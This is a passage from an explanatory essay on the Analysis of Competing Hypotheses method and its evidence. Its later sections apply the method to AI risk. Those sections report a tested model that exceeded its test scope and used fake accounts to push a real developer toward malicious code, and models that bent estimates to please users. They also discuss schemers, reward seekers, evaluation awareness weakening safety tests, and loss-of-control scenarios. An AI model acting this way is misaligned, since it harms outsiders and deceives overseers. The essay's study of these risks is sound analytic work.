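With 25 people in each group, a trial has about an 80 percent chance of detecting a large benefit but would miss a medium one more often than not. A trial would need nearly 400 people in each group to have the same chance of detecting a small benefit, and no experiment on ACH has come close to that size. A small benefit could still matter to an agency that makes thousands of judgments a year, if it took few resources to obtain.

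Power describes what a trial was likely to find, so the confidence interval is a better guide once the results are in. For average error in the UK trial, the interval ran from 0.02 less error with ACH to 0.11 more. Individual analysts' errors had a standard deviation of roughly 0.11, so even the end most favourable to ACH is a benefit of only about a fifth of a standard deviation. Because the estimated error was higher with ACH, the trial is better evidence against a medium benefit, at least on this task, than its sample size suggests.

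The trial is much less informative about whether ACH helps analysts choose the right hypothesis, in this case the right tribe. In the trained group 36 percent chose correctly, compared with 33 percent in the untrained group. With so few people, the 95 percent interval for the difference runs from about 24 percentage points worse with ACH to 29 points better, which is too wide to show whether ACH helps or hurts.

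### Who ran the experiments

Much of the evidence against ACH comes from a few people who often work together. Mandel helped run the UK trial and both experiments published in 2020, and wrote several of the critiques. Dhami worked on the UK trial and led the experiments with finished tables, reported in *Effects of task structure and confirmation bias in alternative hypotheses evaluation* (Dhami, Belton and colleagues, 2024). Mandel and Tetlock recommend that independent research groups test such methods in competition, because scientists can find it hard to escape their own preconceptions.

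Their article says that the trained analysts in the UK trial were "significantly more susceptible" to unpacking effects than the control group. The trial found a difference in that direction, but it was not significant.

Folker, Cheikes and colleagues, Convertino and colleagues, Kretz and colleagues, Whitesmith, Maegherman and colleagues, and Vojtek worked independently of Mandel and Dhami. The null results on bias do not depend on Mandel and Dhami's work, since the Iowa experiment, Whitesmith's experiment and the experiment with law students found no clear overall benefit.

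The evidence on accuracy is less secure. Of the independent researchers, Folker and Vojtek tested most directly whether people got the right answer, and in both experiments the group using a structured method did somewhat better. Mandel and colleagues mention a 2014 study by Wheaton in which the people without ACH were the most accurate, but say it gave too little information to interpret with any confidence. An independent repeat of the UK trial, with several hundred people who were not given the hypotheses, would therefore add more than another small experiment by the same researchers.

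### Evidence from real intelligence work

The National Research Council recommended testing analytic methods in conditions as close as possible to those analysts face. Agencies are best placed to do this, but Artner and colleagues, who interviewed managers and analysts in 2014, found that none of the agencies routinely measured how structured techniques affected the quality of its work. Agency reviewers graded samples of finished reports but did not check whether the judgments in them turned out to be accurate.

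In a preliminary study, Artner and colleagues reviewed a small sample of publications from the CIA, the Defense Intelligence Agency and the National Intelligence Council, which produces assessments for the whole American intelligence community. The minority of papers that used structured techniques generally considered a broader range of outcomes and implications than the others.

This is the nearest thing to field evidence that such techniques widen an analyst's list of possibilities, but it is weak evidence for ACH. The sample covered many techniques, including some designed to produce alternative scenarios, and a paper that used one of those would cover more outcomes almost by definition. The analysts also were not assigned their methods at random, and those with more time or an obviously open question may have been more likely both to use a technique and to discuss several outcomes.

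It is hard to measure the accuracy of real assessments because officials act on them. An analyst who predicted an Indian nuclear test in 1995 would have appeared to be wrong, because American pressure made India call the test off. An agency could avoid part of this problem by evaluating teams' lists of hypotheses instead. It could randomly assign some teams to use ACH on comparable questions, then later count how often each group's lists had included what happened.

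## Repairs and alternatives

Until an agency runs that experiment, people who have to compare hypotheses can correct the analysts' answers, train the analysts differently, change the matrix or keep a better record of the reasoning. The best evidence is for correcting the answers, which takes a few minutes and doesn't require a matrix.

### Making the probabilities add up

In the UK trial, the analysts' probabilities for the four tribes added up to far more than 1. Anyone can see that such answers are wrong without knowing the man's tribe, and simple arithmetic will repair them. Mandel and colleagues replaced each analyst's answers with the closest set of probabilities that adds up to 1, a step they call coherentizing.

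Their example is an analyst who answers 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3. The total is 1.2, so the excess is 0.2. Sharing it equally takes 0.05 off each answer:

0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.3 → 0.15, 0.25, 0.35, 0.25

"Closest" means that the sum of the squared changes is as small as possible. The square root of that sum also measures how incoherent the analyst's answers were. Here it is √(4 × 0.05²), or 0.10, and it would be zero for someone whose answers already added up to 1.

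Correcting all 50 analysts' answers this way cut their average error by 35 percent, from 0.23 to 0.15. Measured in standard deviations, the improvement was about twice as large for the analysts who had used ACH, whose totals had been further from 1.

The correction doesn't help an analyst work out which tribe is more likely. The analyst in the earlier example gives Acanda and Bango 0.40 each and Conda and Dengo 0.60 each. Subtracting 0.25 from every answer leaves 0.15, 0.15, 0.35 and 0.35. This reduces the error from 0.25 to 0.055, but Conda and Dengo are still tied. An analyst who had ranked the wrong tribe first would still rank it first after the correction.

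Mandel and colleagues compared each analyst's corrected answers with the same numbers shuffled among the tribes. The average error was 0.16 for the shuffled answers and 0.13 for the unshuffled ones, so the analysts' knowledge of which number went with which tribe reduced the average error by only 0.03.

That check used a simpler correction, dividing each answer by the total. The analyst's answers of 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3 would become about 0.17, 0.25, 0.33 and 0.25. Division did slightly better in the trial, with an average error of 0.13 compared with 0.15 for the closest set. Mandel and colleagues warn, however, that one problem isn't enough to show which correction is better.

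Division is also safer for unlikely hypotheses. Suppose an analyst gives four hypotheses probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.1 and 0. The closest set that adds up to 1 is 0.55, 0.45, 0 and 0, which rules out a hypothesis the analyst had given a 10 percent chance. Division leaves it at about 6 percent. If that hypothesis is a surprise attack, keeping it on the list probably matters more than a small difference in average error.

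Both corrections assume that exactly one of the listed hypotheses is true. If the true explanation is missing from the list, making the listed probabilities add up to 1 gives it a probability of zero. The analyst should therefore add "something else" to the list and give it a probability before making either correction.

### Averaging several people's answers

When there is more than one analyst, the next step is to average their corrected probabilities for each hypothesis. If one analyst gives Conda 0.35 and another gives it 0.55, the average is 0.45. The averages add up to 1 as long as each analyst's probabilities do.

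Correcting the answers of all 50 UK analysts and then averaging them reduced the error from the original 0.23 to 0.09, a 61 percent drop. An agency would not need 50 people to get much of this benefit. Going from one analyst to two made a lower error significantly more likely, as did going from two to three, but adding a fourth or more made no significant difference.

The 61 percent reduction in error should be read with caution, because averaging random answers reduced their error by a similar amount. The average of many random answers approaches 0.25 for each tribe, which has an error of only 0.135. Even the error of 0.09 is hardly better than what an analyst would get by repeating the base rates.

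The order of the tribes is better evidence that averaging uncovered some knowledge. As the groups grew, the analysts' average answers came closer to the correct order, while averages of random answers did not. Individual analysts apparently knew a little about which tribes were more likely, and averaging removed some of the errors that had hidden this knowledge.

Mandel and colleagues also tried giving more weight to coherent analysts. Someone who answered 0.5 for all four tribes counted only 8 percent as much as someone whose answers added up to 1. This did slightly worse than a plain average, which is a reasonable default. Weighting by coherence had worked well in an earlier study of general-knowledge questions, perhaps because coherent people there also knew more of the facts. In the UK trial everyone had the same facts, so coherence was less useful as a sign of knowledge.

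In their experiment with a repeated clue, Karvetski and colleagues also found that correcting and averaging produced large gains in accuracy. They tried many ways of doing both, so the benefit probably doesn't depend on one formula. A test with vaguer evidence, run by other researchers, would still be useful.

Averaging also can't remove a mistake that everyone makes. If three analysts all believe Curveball, the average of their probabilities will reflect the same error. Averaging works best when people make different mistakes, which is a reason to collect their probabilities before they discuss the case.

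Some evidence for averaging comes from real intelligence work. Mandel and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Stastny and Lehner of a classified prediction market, in which American analysts' forecasts were substantially more accurate than forecasts on the same questions produced in the usual way. The market also showed participants the combined forecast, so averaging may not explain all of the improvement.

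An agency that tracks the accuracy of its forecasts can also adjust new ones. Mandel and Barnes found that intelligence analysts' forecasts were too cautious, and that moving them closer to 0 or 100 percent removed much of the error. If events that a unit calls 70 percent likely happen 85 percent of the time, its managers can treat its next "70 percent" as a higher probability. Without past forecasts to check, they would have to guess the size and even the direction of the adjustment.

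### Training people with counts

These corrections don't make analysts themselves better at weighing evidence, which was the aim of a brief tutorial that Mandel gave to 43 trainee analysts at the Canadian Forces School for Military Intelligence. The trainees did eight problems before the tutorial and eight equally difficult ones afterwards.

In one problem, a stranger belongs to one of two equally large groups and has an attribute, such as being a smoker, that occurs in 42 percent of group A and 2 percent of group B. A common mistake is to treat these likelihoods as the probabilities that the stranger belongs to each group, which leaves 56 percent unaccounted for.

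The tutorial taught trainees to convert the percentages into numbers of people and draw them as a branching tree. For this problem, they could imagine 100 people in each group. Then 42 people in A and 2 in B have the attribute, a total of 44. The probability of A is 42 out of 44, or 95 percent, and the probability of B is 2 out of 44, or 5 percent.

| | Before the tutorial | After |
|---|---|---|
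| Average total of the two probabilities | 0.91 | 0.99 |
| Average total where the common mistake gives less than 1 | 0.83 | 0.95 |
| Average total where the common mistake gives more than 1 | 0.99 | 1.02 |
| Trainees whose answers added up to 1 every time | 54% | 83% |

The last row leaves out three trainees who had answered "fifty-fifty" to most of the first set. The tutorial raised totals that were too low and barely changed those that were already right, so trainees didn't simply learn to give bigger numbers. The weakest trainees improved most.

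The study had no control group, so practice on the first eight problems may explain part of the improvement. The two groups in each problem were also the same size, so the results can't show whether trainees learned to use base rates. This is a serious gap for repairing ACH, because few of the trained UK analysts used base rates.

Longer experiments by Sedlmeier and Gigerenzer, which Mandel cites, suggest that the benefit may last. People who spent an hour or two learning with counts did as well five weeks later as on the first day, and in one experiment the benefit lasted three months. People who learned the formula usually got worse over time.

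Mandel concedes that Bayes' theorem is of limited use to analysts at present, because few assessments rest on quantified evidence. But checking that probabilities add up is useful even when an analyst expresses them only in words. For example, a report can't sensibly call one explanation "almost certain" and also put the chance that it is wrong at "fifty-fifty".

The National Research Council wanted every analyst to know enough about formal methods to recognise what kind of problem they had and to talk to an expert who could apply the method fully, so not every analyst would need to be good at the calculations.

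### Putting probabilities in the matrix

An analyst can keep the table and repair several of its faults by entering likelihoods and adding a row for the base rates. In the earlier bombing example, suppose group A carried out half of the similar attacks on record, B a fifth and C the rest.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Laboratory finds fertiliser | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
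| Mobile phone set off the bomb | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Product of the column | 0.080 | 0.048 | 0.024 |
| Probability | 52.6% | 31.6% | 15.8% |

When the groups were equally likely at the start, B led with 50 percent. The base rates now put A ahead.

Often no such records exist, but the analyst can still report how much the evidence favours one group over another. Here the likelihoods multiply to 0.24 for B and 0.16 for A, a ratio of 1.5. So A is more likely than B only if it was more than 1.5 times as likely before the evidence. Readers who disagree about the base rates can then see whether their disagreement changes the conclusion.

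The analyst can treat an uncertain likelihood in the same way. If B uses phones in between 40 and 80 percent of its attacks, its product lies between 0.032 and 0.064. Group A's product is higher across that range, so the analyst doesn't need to settle the exact figure.

Related evidence takes more thought. A police statement that repeats the laboratory's finding gets a note beside the original rather than its own row. A second laboratory's test of the same residue gets a new row, because its result adds something if the first laboratory might have been wrong. That row records how likely the second laboratory would be to find fertiliser, given that the first one did. The probability might be 0.95 if A planted the bomb and 0.90 if B or C did, which raises the probability of A to 54 percent. Entering 0.80 and 0.40 again, as though the two tests were unrelated, would raise it to 69 percent.

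For a case with dozens of linked reports, a Bayesian network of the kind Valtorta and colleagues propose works better than a table, but someone still has to identify the links and quantify them.

The arithmetic in this version of the matrix is right, but the answer is only as good as the likelihoods the analyst enters. In Karvetski and colleagues' experiment, people who used a step-by-step form of Bayes' theorem were no more accurate than those who didn't. The table is most useful when the numbers come from records, or when the analyst wants to find out which numbers would change the conclusion. If the evidence is a vague rumour, an invented likelihood of 0.63 is no more informative than a minus sign.

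Swapping the rows and columns before ranking the hypotheses, as the experiment with finished tables suggests, requires no numbers at all.

### Recording the argument behind a rating

A colleague can't see from a minus sign or a likelihood why the analyst chose it. The easiest remedy is to write a sentence explaining each important rating, along with the best objection to it. In *Argumentation in the Intelligence Domain*, Visser, Zografistou and colleagues compare the hypotheses and evidence in intelligence work with the standpoints and arguments that scholars of debate study. Analysts argue when they work in teams, and their finished reports are arguments too.

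Software engineers have tried combining ACH with argumentation. In *Resolving Goal Conflicts via Argumentation-Based Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, Murukannaiah, Kalia and colleagues present Arg-ACH, a method for projects in which people want incompatible things from a new system. For example, one person might want an app to track its users' location, while another believes users would refuse. Arg-ACH uses ACH to draw out people's goals and beliefs, and recorded arguments to find where a belief conflicts with a goal.

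A trial of Arg-ACH with 20 students concerned conflicts over what a system should do. Unlike the Zuma problem, these conflicts have no hidden true answer, so the trial can't show whether recording arguments helps people judge which explanation is correct.

Recorded arguments can also show an analyst what to check next. Robinson (2021), in *Value of Information for Argumentation based Intelligence Analysis*, treats an analysis as a network in which some arguments attack others. An argument stands if nothing attacks it, or if other arguments defeat everything that does. The Iraq example could include these three:

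- Iraq will not retaliate.
- Iraq has increased its broadcasts to agents, so it is preparing something.
- The increase in broadcasts was a routine exercise.

The argument about broadcasts attacks "Iraq will not retaliate", and the argument about the exercise attacks the one about broadcasts. "Iraq will not retaliate" therefore stands only as long as the argument about the exercise does, so the analyst should first find out whether there was an exercise.

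Robinson, who works at Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, measures the value of an argument by how much the conclusion changes when someone adds or removes it. The more usual measure is how much a piece of information increases the analyst's certainty. Robinson avoids that measure because it can encourage people to collect support for the leading hypothesis.

Analysts can also assign probabilities to the arguments. If there is a 70 percent chance that the argument about the exercise holds, and the other two are certain to be in the network, then "Iraq will not retaliate" stands with a probability of 0.7. This is the chance that the hypothesis survives the objections somebody has written down, rather than the chance of no retaliation. A hypothesis to which nobody has objected would score 1.

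Robinson demonstrates the method on a maritime intelligence problem. This shows that the calculation works, but showing that the method improves analysts' judgment would require comparing analysts who use it with analysts who work in their own way.

### Can a language model do it?

Software must be able to read an analysis to help with it. *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, a web page from Robinson's laboratory, sets out Heuer's worked example in a form meant for both people and machines. Language models can now read ordinary prose, so an analyst could give one the reports directly and ask it to carry out ACH.

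A large experiment from July 2026 offers some indirect evidence on how well that would work. In *Before the Action*, Zhong, Jiang and colleagues (2026) built a test called HypoArena from 988 real research papers, accident reports, financial analyses and accounts of computer failures. They removed the conclusions and asked 15 models to propose hypotheses worth investigating. Each model did the task once directly and once with a library of 12 analytic techniques to choose from, including ACH.

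Another model compared the answers in pairs, on criteria such as how well the facts supported each hypothesis and whether the hypotheses were really different. The results gave each model a rating, much as in chess. When human experts judged 1,500 of the comparisons, they ranked the models in nearly the same order.

On average, the techniques made almost no difference to the models' ratings. Nine models' ratings rose and six fell, with changes ranging from a gain of 88 points to a loss of 58.

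But that average combines opposite effects in the published ratings. In the three investigative fields (finance, computer failures and accidents), the techniques raised the ratings of 11 of the 15 models, by an average of 25 points across all 15. In the three scientific fields, they lowered the ratings of 12 models, and the average loss was also 25 points. The investigative tasks called for several hypotheses and the scientific ones for a single hypothesis, so techniques for comparing hypotheses may help mainly when a task calls for more than one. The effect is small compared with the gap of more than 300 points between the best and worst models. It also needs a separate test, because Zhong and colleagues did not design the experiment to look for it.

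The experiment can't show what ACH contributed, because the models could use other techniques or combine several. The ratings also measured the quality of the hypotheses, and a well-argued hypothesis can be false. Zhong and colleagues noticed that some models generated many plausible explanations along the way but submitted only a few. ACH works by elimination and could easily make that worse, so it is worth asking a model for its full list before asking it to rank anything.

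Models may also lean towards the answer the user wants. Allen and Peterson (2026), in *Intelligence Without Integrity*, gave 14 models invented data on hospital prices before and after a merger. The data contained a price increase that averaged about 4 percent by the end of the period. One version of the request asked the model to determine the merger's effect on prices. Another began, "I want to show that hospitals did not raise prices post merger." A third asked for the opposite result.

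The data were identical each time, so the estimates should have been too. But the models that were most accurate after the neutral request often changed their estimates the most when the user wanted to find no increase. Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok-4 all reduced their estimates sharply.

Allen and Peterson argue that a helpful assistant might present the result more gently but should not change it, even when the user asks it to make a case, as the user did here. That seems right for an analyst's assistant, because a model that lowers its estimate to please the user introduces the kind of bias Heuer feared in analysts, who might favor the conclusions they wanted.

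The link between accuracy and pliability is less certain, because it comes from 14 models from four companies, and newer models may behave differently. Whether or not it holds, analysts should not tell the model which hypothesis they favour. They can also run the same matrix twice, claiming to favour a different hypothesis each time, and distrust any rating that changes.

Neither experiment tested whether a model can fill in an ACH matrix correctly. The Zuma problem would be a good test because it has a right answer, and researchers could change the tribes and percentages so that the new version was not in any model's training data. They could then compare the model's matrix with its direct answer and with the answer from Bayes' theorem.

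In *Analytic Abduction*, Pareschi (2026) proposes dividing the work between people and a language model. The model suggests rival explanations, experts adjust how strongly the explanations reinforce or weaken one another, and officials decide in advance how high an explanation must score before anyone acts on it. If no explanation scores high enough, the system reports which remain plausible and what evidence would distinguish between them. This is close to what Heuer wanted from his last two steps, and setting the threshold beforehand would make it harder to settle on a favourite too soon.

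Pareschi illustrates the idea with an epidemic and a cyberattack but doesn't test whether it improves decisions. The scoring is weak because it starts from how close the text of an explanation is in meaning to the text of the observations. A report of fever would therefore count in favour of both malaria and flu.

### Choosing an option

For an analyst with an hour and two colleagues, the best choice is for each person to write down their probabilities separately and make them add up to 1, and then to average the three sets. The other options suit more specific problems.

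| Problem | What to try | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Good records of similar cases exist | Counts, or a matrix with likelihoods and base rates | This case may differ from the past ones |
| Many reports come from a few sources | One row for each original source | A shared source may go unnoticed |
| Colleagues disagree and don't know why | A written argument and objection for each important rating | The most persuasive argument may be wrong |
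| The true explanation may not be on the list | Separate lists from colleagues and a language model, plus "something else" | Everyone may miss the same possibility |
| The evidence is too vague for numbers | A short list of the items that separate the hypotheses, with no total score | Readers may not know how confident the analyst is |

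## Setting up a comparison of AI risk scenarios

People who study the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) face much the same problem as Heuer's analysts. They have to compare several possibilities using incomplete evidence, and the system they are studying may be concealing something. An ACH matrix seems suited to this, but before drawing one up, an analyst has to separate the scenarios that explain how an existing system behaves from those that forecast what AI may do to the world. Most of the forecasts also need rewording.

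### Explanations and forecasts

An explanation concerns something that is already true or false, even if nobody knows which. *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), from the company Anthropic, describes behaviour that needs explaining. The UK's AI Security Institute had asked Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, and had deliberately left internet access on. In 9 of 43 runs (21 percent), the model went beyond the intended scope of the test in ways that affected real people and organisations. For example, it used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code.

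Newer models behaved better. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether the cause is better training or the newer models' ability to tell when someone is testing them.

These rival explanations could both be partly right, so they are not yet suitable as two columns of a matrix. A better question is how a newer model would behave in a test it could not recognise. Suppose, to use invented figures, that it misbehaves in 2 percent of ordinary test runs. If the rate stays at 2 percent when the testers disguise the test, recognising tests explains none of the improvement. If the rate rises to 21 percent, recognising tests explains all of the improvement, and if it rises to 10 percent, both explanations are partly right. These answers are mutually exclusive, although the result depends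 on how well the testers disguise the test.

A forecast is about something that hasn't happened yet and that people can still prevent. ACH can be applied to forecasts, as in Heuer's own example of whether Iraq would retaliate. But that question was about one government's next move, while forecasts about AI often cover a decade and depend on companies, governments and the technology itself.

Putting both kinds in one matrix causes confusion. "This model is hiding its aims" and "AI will cause a catastrophe by 2035" are not alternatives, because either could be true without the other. The explanation is an input to the forecast:

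P(catastrophe) = P(catastrophe given hidden aims) × P(hidden aims) + P(catastrophe given no hidden aims) × P(no hidden aims)

As an example with invented numbers, a model might have a 5 percent chance of having hidden aims, with a 20 percent chance of catastrophe if it has them and a 2 percent chance if it doesn't. The overall probability of catastrophe is then 2.9 percent. About two-thirds of that comes from cases where the model has no hidden aims, so proving that it has none would lower the forecast only to 2 percent.

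### Scenarios that can come true together

Boaz Barak (2026), in *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, offers a convenient list of forecasts. Barak, a computer scientist with posts at Harvard and the AI company OpenAI, asks readers to imagine that the arrival of very capable AI has gone badly, and to work out what could have led there. His list has five families of scenario:

- Misuse, in which people use AI to cause a catastrophe, such as an attack with a biological weapon.
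- Loss of control, in which AI systems take power from humans or cause them mass harm.
- Concentration of power, in which a few people use AI or the wealth it brings to take control of a democratic country.
- A geopolitical shift, in which authoritarian countries gain power over democracies.
- A "hot mess", in which many lesser harms combine and no single cause stands out.

Barak describes these families as "non-mutually-exclusive", and in one of his stories they contribute to one another. Job losses turn the public against AI. A terrorist group then uses AI in an attack that falls short of a catastrophe. The US government panics and withdraws new models from general use, so only the companies and the security services have the best systems. China begins a secret programme of its own, and eventually one side thinks it has a temporary lead and is tempted to strike first.

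An ACH matrix handles such a story badly. The terrorist attack is evidence that serious misuse is possible, so it gets a plus under misuse. It also makes concentration of power more likely, because of how the government reacts. Making one scenario more likely doesn't make the other less likely, but ACH works by elimination, so it needs evidence that counts against some of the scenarios.

The probabilities also work differently. The next table covers the first three families, using invented figures for 100 ways the years to 2035 could go.

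| What happens by the end of 2035 | Futures out of 100 |
|---|---|
| None of the three | 70 |
| Misuse only | 8 |
| Loss of control only | 4 |
| Concentration of power only | 9 |
| Misuse and concentration of power | 4 |
| Misuse and loss of control | 1 |
| Loss of control and concentration of power | 2 |
| All three | 2 |

Misuse occurs in 15 of these futures, loss of control in 9 and concentration of power in 17. Those numbers add up to 41, but only 30 futures have at least one catastrophe, because some have two or three. In another set of futures, the three numbers could correctly add up to more than 100.

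The correction that worked best in the UK trial would therefore distort the estimates here. Dividing each probability by the total of 0.41 gives 37 percent for misuse, 22 percent for loss of control and 41 percent for concentration of power. These add up to 100 percent, which would imply that exactly one of the three catastrophes will happen.

The chance of at least one catastrophe still can't be lower than the largest of the three probabilities or higher than their sum. Someone who gives the three probabilities above and then puts the chance of at least one catastrophe at 10 or 50 percent has made an error that a colleague can spot without knowing anything about AI.

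Barak's thought experiment also makes it easy to confuse how likely the hot mess scenario is with how likely it is to be the cause if things turn out badly. He guesses that a hot mess will be the cause in that case, but he thinks a good outcome is more likely than not. If AI had a 20 percent chance of turning out very badly, and a hot mess accounted for half of the bad outcomes, the hot mess scenario would have a probability of 10 percent.

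### Wording forecasts so that only one answer can be true

The simplest remedy is to ask a separate yes-or-no question about each scenario and give each question its own two-column matrix. "Yes" and "no" exclude each other, so their probabilities must add up to 1.

Each question needs a date and a threshold. "Will misuse of AI cause a catastrophe?" might become "Before 2036, will an attack that relied on AI kill at least 10,000 people?" "Relied on" also needs a definition, since nearly every attacker may soon use AI for something. A question about loss of control is harder to word. "Before 2036, will an AI system keep running for a month after its developer has tried to shut it down?" would be fairly easy to judge, but this could happen without much harm. Concentration of power may come so gradually that people still disagree afterwards about whether it happened.

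Another approach is to ask which catastrophe will come first. In the invented futures, the answer might be misuse in 13, concentration of power in 11, loss of control in 6 and none by the deadline in 70. These add up to 100, so the four answers could share one matrix. But an analyst would learn less about each danger. Loss of control occurs in 9 of the futures but comes first in only 6, so anyone who read the 6 percent as its probability would underestimate it by a third.

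An analyst can also list every combination, as the table of futures does. This loses no information, but the number of rows doubles with each added scenario. Three scenarios need 8 rows and Barak's first four families need 16, and it is hard to see what evidence would distinguish most of those combinations. Separate yes-or-no questions will usually be better, with a question about a combination only where a decision depends on it.

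The hot mess scenario can't be a column as Barak describes it, because he means it to cover both "none of the above" and "all of the above". To make it exclusive, the analyst could define it as AI leaving the world much worse off while none of the other four scenarios reaches its threshold. That definition may leave out some of what Barak had in mind, since his example ends with the temptation to start a war.

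People respond to forecasts, and rewording doesn't remove that difficulty. Barak points out that a measure against one danger can make another worse. Restricting the best models to governments and trusted companies might prevent misuse but concentrate power. It therefore helps to ask each question twice, once assuming governments restrict access and once assuming they don't.

Scenarios that involve a long chain of reactions need a different tool from ACH. *Extended Scenario Bundle Analysis* (Pitz and Ferraz, 2026) develops a method from game theory in which analysts draw a tree of what each actor could do and how the others would respond. They consider this interaction central to their method and peripheral to ACH, and suggest using the two together. For example, an analyst might use ACH to judge what the Chinese government believes about American AI, then use the tree to work out how it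 would act on that belief.

### Four kinds of model that would pass the same training

Explanations of a model's behaviour are closer to what Heuer had in mind. Developers train a model partly by scoring what it does and adjusting it so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more common. The scores record what the model did, and different goals can lead to the same behaviour. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes four kinds of model that could all perform well. Suppose the developers are training a model to write software, and score it on whether its programs work:

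- A "training saint" pursues the goal that the scoring process specifies, which here is to write programs that work.
- A reward seeker pursues the score itself. It writes working programs because they score well, and would cheat if cheating scored better.
- A model with a misgeneralised goal pursues something else that happened to go along with good scores, such as programs that look like those of expert programmers. It isn't trying to win high scores.
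- A "schemer" performs well in order to gain power later, for itself or for other AI systems. It pretends to share its developers' aims because a model that revealed different ones might be retrained or never released.

These can be the columns of a matrix. The ratings below are illustrative. A plus marks evidence we would expect to see if the explanation were true.

| Observation | Training saint | Reward seeker | Misgeneralised goal | Schemer |
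|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores well throughout training | + | + | + | + |
| Refuses to help with a weapon in a safety test | + | + | + | + |
| Tells its developers that it shares their aims | + | + | + | + |
| Follows instructions in an office where staff check its work | + | + | + | + |

Good behaviour is consistent with all four hypotheses, so each has an inconsistency score of zero, and an analyst who followed step 4 would delete every row. A hundred more observations of the same kind would be deleted too. This is useful in one respect, because it stops the analyst from treating a long record of good behaviour as strong support for the saint hypothesis.

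Bad behaviour may be more informative. Barak argues that when current models go wrong, the failure is usually related to the task. A model might exploit a loophole in its instructions or break an obvious rule to finish, but it generally doesn't pretend to do the task while pursuing some unrelated goal. He calls this "bounded misalignment". The Mythos 5 incident arguably fits his description, if the model went after outsiders to get the data it had been told to find. Such behaviour counts against the saint, and probably a little against a careful schemer, which would have had good reason not to attract attention during a test.

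Barak acknowledges the obvious reply that models may already be scheming too well for anyone to notice. The remedy, as with any deception hypothesis in ACH, is to make the hypothesis specific enough that evidence could show it is wrong.

Carlsmith's analysis suggests one way to do this. A schemer has to do extra reasoning, such as checking whether it can safely act on its real goal, and that may reduce its performance. If so, its performance should drop more than other models' when developers give it less time or make it reason in writing that people can read. Barak recommends monitoring models throughout training, when a model beginning to scheme might still be bad at hiding it. Both suggestions would add rows on which the columns differ, though neither would expose a schemer that was already highly skilled.

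The four columns may also not cover every case. A model could have a mixture of these motives or pursue different goals in different situations, and Carlsmith thinks models' goals will probably be messy. The matrix needs a fifth column for mixed or unstable goals, even though it will be hard to say what evidence to expect under it, as with the hypothesis "Iraq will retaliate in some other way".

### What a clean test is worth

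Passing a safety test is some evidence that a model is safe if the test would catch even a few bad models, although an empty matrix suggests otherwise. All the numbers in the following example are invented.

A company is testing a model for hidden misalignment, meaning that the model has aims that conflict with its developers' and conceals them. Before the test, the probability of this is 5 percent. If the model has hidden misalignment, the test will come back clean with probability 0.80, because the model will usually recognise the test or have no reason to misbehave in it. If the model does not, a clean result has probability 0.95, which allows for false alarms. After one clean result, the probability of hidden misalignment is:

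(0.80 × 0.05) ÷ (0.80 × 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.95) = 4.2 percent

The test barely changed the probability, because the likelihood ratio of 0.80 to 0.95 is close to one. An alarm has likelihoods of 0.20 and 0.05, so it would have been more informative, raising the probability to 17 percent.

Small reductions add up if the tests are independent, meaning that a misaligned model that passes one is no more likely than before to pass the next. In that case, ten clean results multiply the odds by 0.80 ÷ 0.95 ten times, which lowers the probability to 0.9 percent.

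But suppose the ten tests share a weakness, such as all looking artificial in the same way, so that a model able to recognise one can recognise them all. If the tests always give the same result, the other nine add no evidence, and the probability stays at 4.2 percent. Real tests will usually fall somewhere between this case and full independence. The next table sorts the ten tests into families, with identical results within each family and independent results between families.

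| Independent families among the ten tests | Probability of hidden misalignment after ten clean results |
|---|---|
| 1 | 4.2% |
| 2 | 3.6% |
| 5 | 2.2% |
| 10 | 0.9% |

Running more tests of the same kind is therefore much less useful than finding a different kind. Passing a single test that caught 90 percent of misaligned models, with the same rate of false alarms, would lower the probability of misalignment from 5 percent to under 0.6 percent, more than passing all ten independent tests would.

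A perfect record can even be slight evidence of misalignment. Suppose 80 percent of misaligned models recognise every test and always pass, while honest models have a random 5 percent chance of a false alarm on each test. An honest model then has only a 60 percent chance of passing all ten tests. A misaligned model is more likely to do so, and a perfect record therefore raises the probability of misalignment from 5 percent to 6.6 percent.

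ACH can't represent any of these differences. A clean result is likely under both hypotheses, so an analyst would mark it consistent with both. After ten clean results, the two hypotheses are still tied at zero, whether the tests are independent or copies of one another. The UK defence handbook's scale doesn't break the tie, because 0.80 and 0.95 both fall in its top band. Treating the results as uninformative happens to be nearly right if the tests share a blind spot, but if they are independent, doing so ignores evidence that should have cut the odds of hidden misalignment by more than 80 percent.

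Trying to fix this by giving each clean result a minus under hidden misalignment would be the opposite mistake. Ten tests would score −10 even if nine were copies of the first. Karvetski and Mandel described this kind of double counting among ACH users.

The starting probability also matters. Carlsmith put the chance of scheming at about 25 percent for models somewhat better than humans, assuming that developers trained them with standard methods and that the models had coherent goals and understood their own situation. Someone who started from 25 percent would be at 22 percent after one clean test and still at 5.6 percent after ten independent ones. Two people could agree about every test and still disagree about whether to release the model because they started from different probabilities, which an ACH matrix doesn't record.

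### Anthropic's risk report and METR's review

The likelihoods in that example are invented because nobody knows the real ones, and there is good reason to suspect that different tests miss the same problems. Cotra (2026) observes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies publish scores on various tests of alignment (how closely a model's aims match those its developers intended), but that it is hard to tell whether training merely taught the models to do well on those tests. If it did, every test that resembles the training would have the same flaw.

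Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that someone is testing it, could have the same effect. In March, METR (2026), which evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's report on an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6. METR agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from the model's misaligned actions was very low but not negligible. However, it thought evaluation awareness might have weakened the results of Anthropic's alignment assessment. It also found some minor misbehaviour that the assessment had missed, which suggested there might be more.

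In August 2026 Anthropic published a longer report on its newer models. A commentary published the next day, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes that the company had raised its rating of the risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low". Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also argues that a model is very unlikely to be severely misaligned throughout its behaviour without the company knowing. It supports this with four claims, based on experience with earlier models, experience with adversarially designed training, the new models' particular training, and their alignment assessment.

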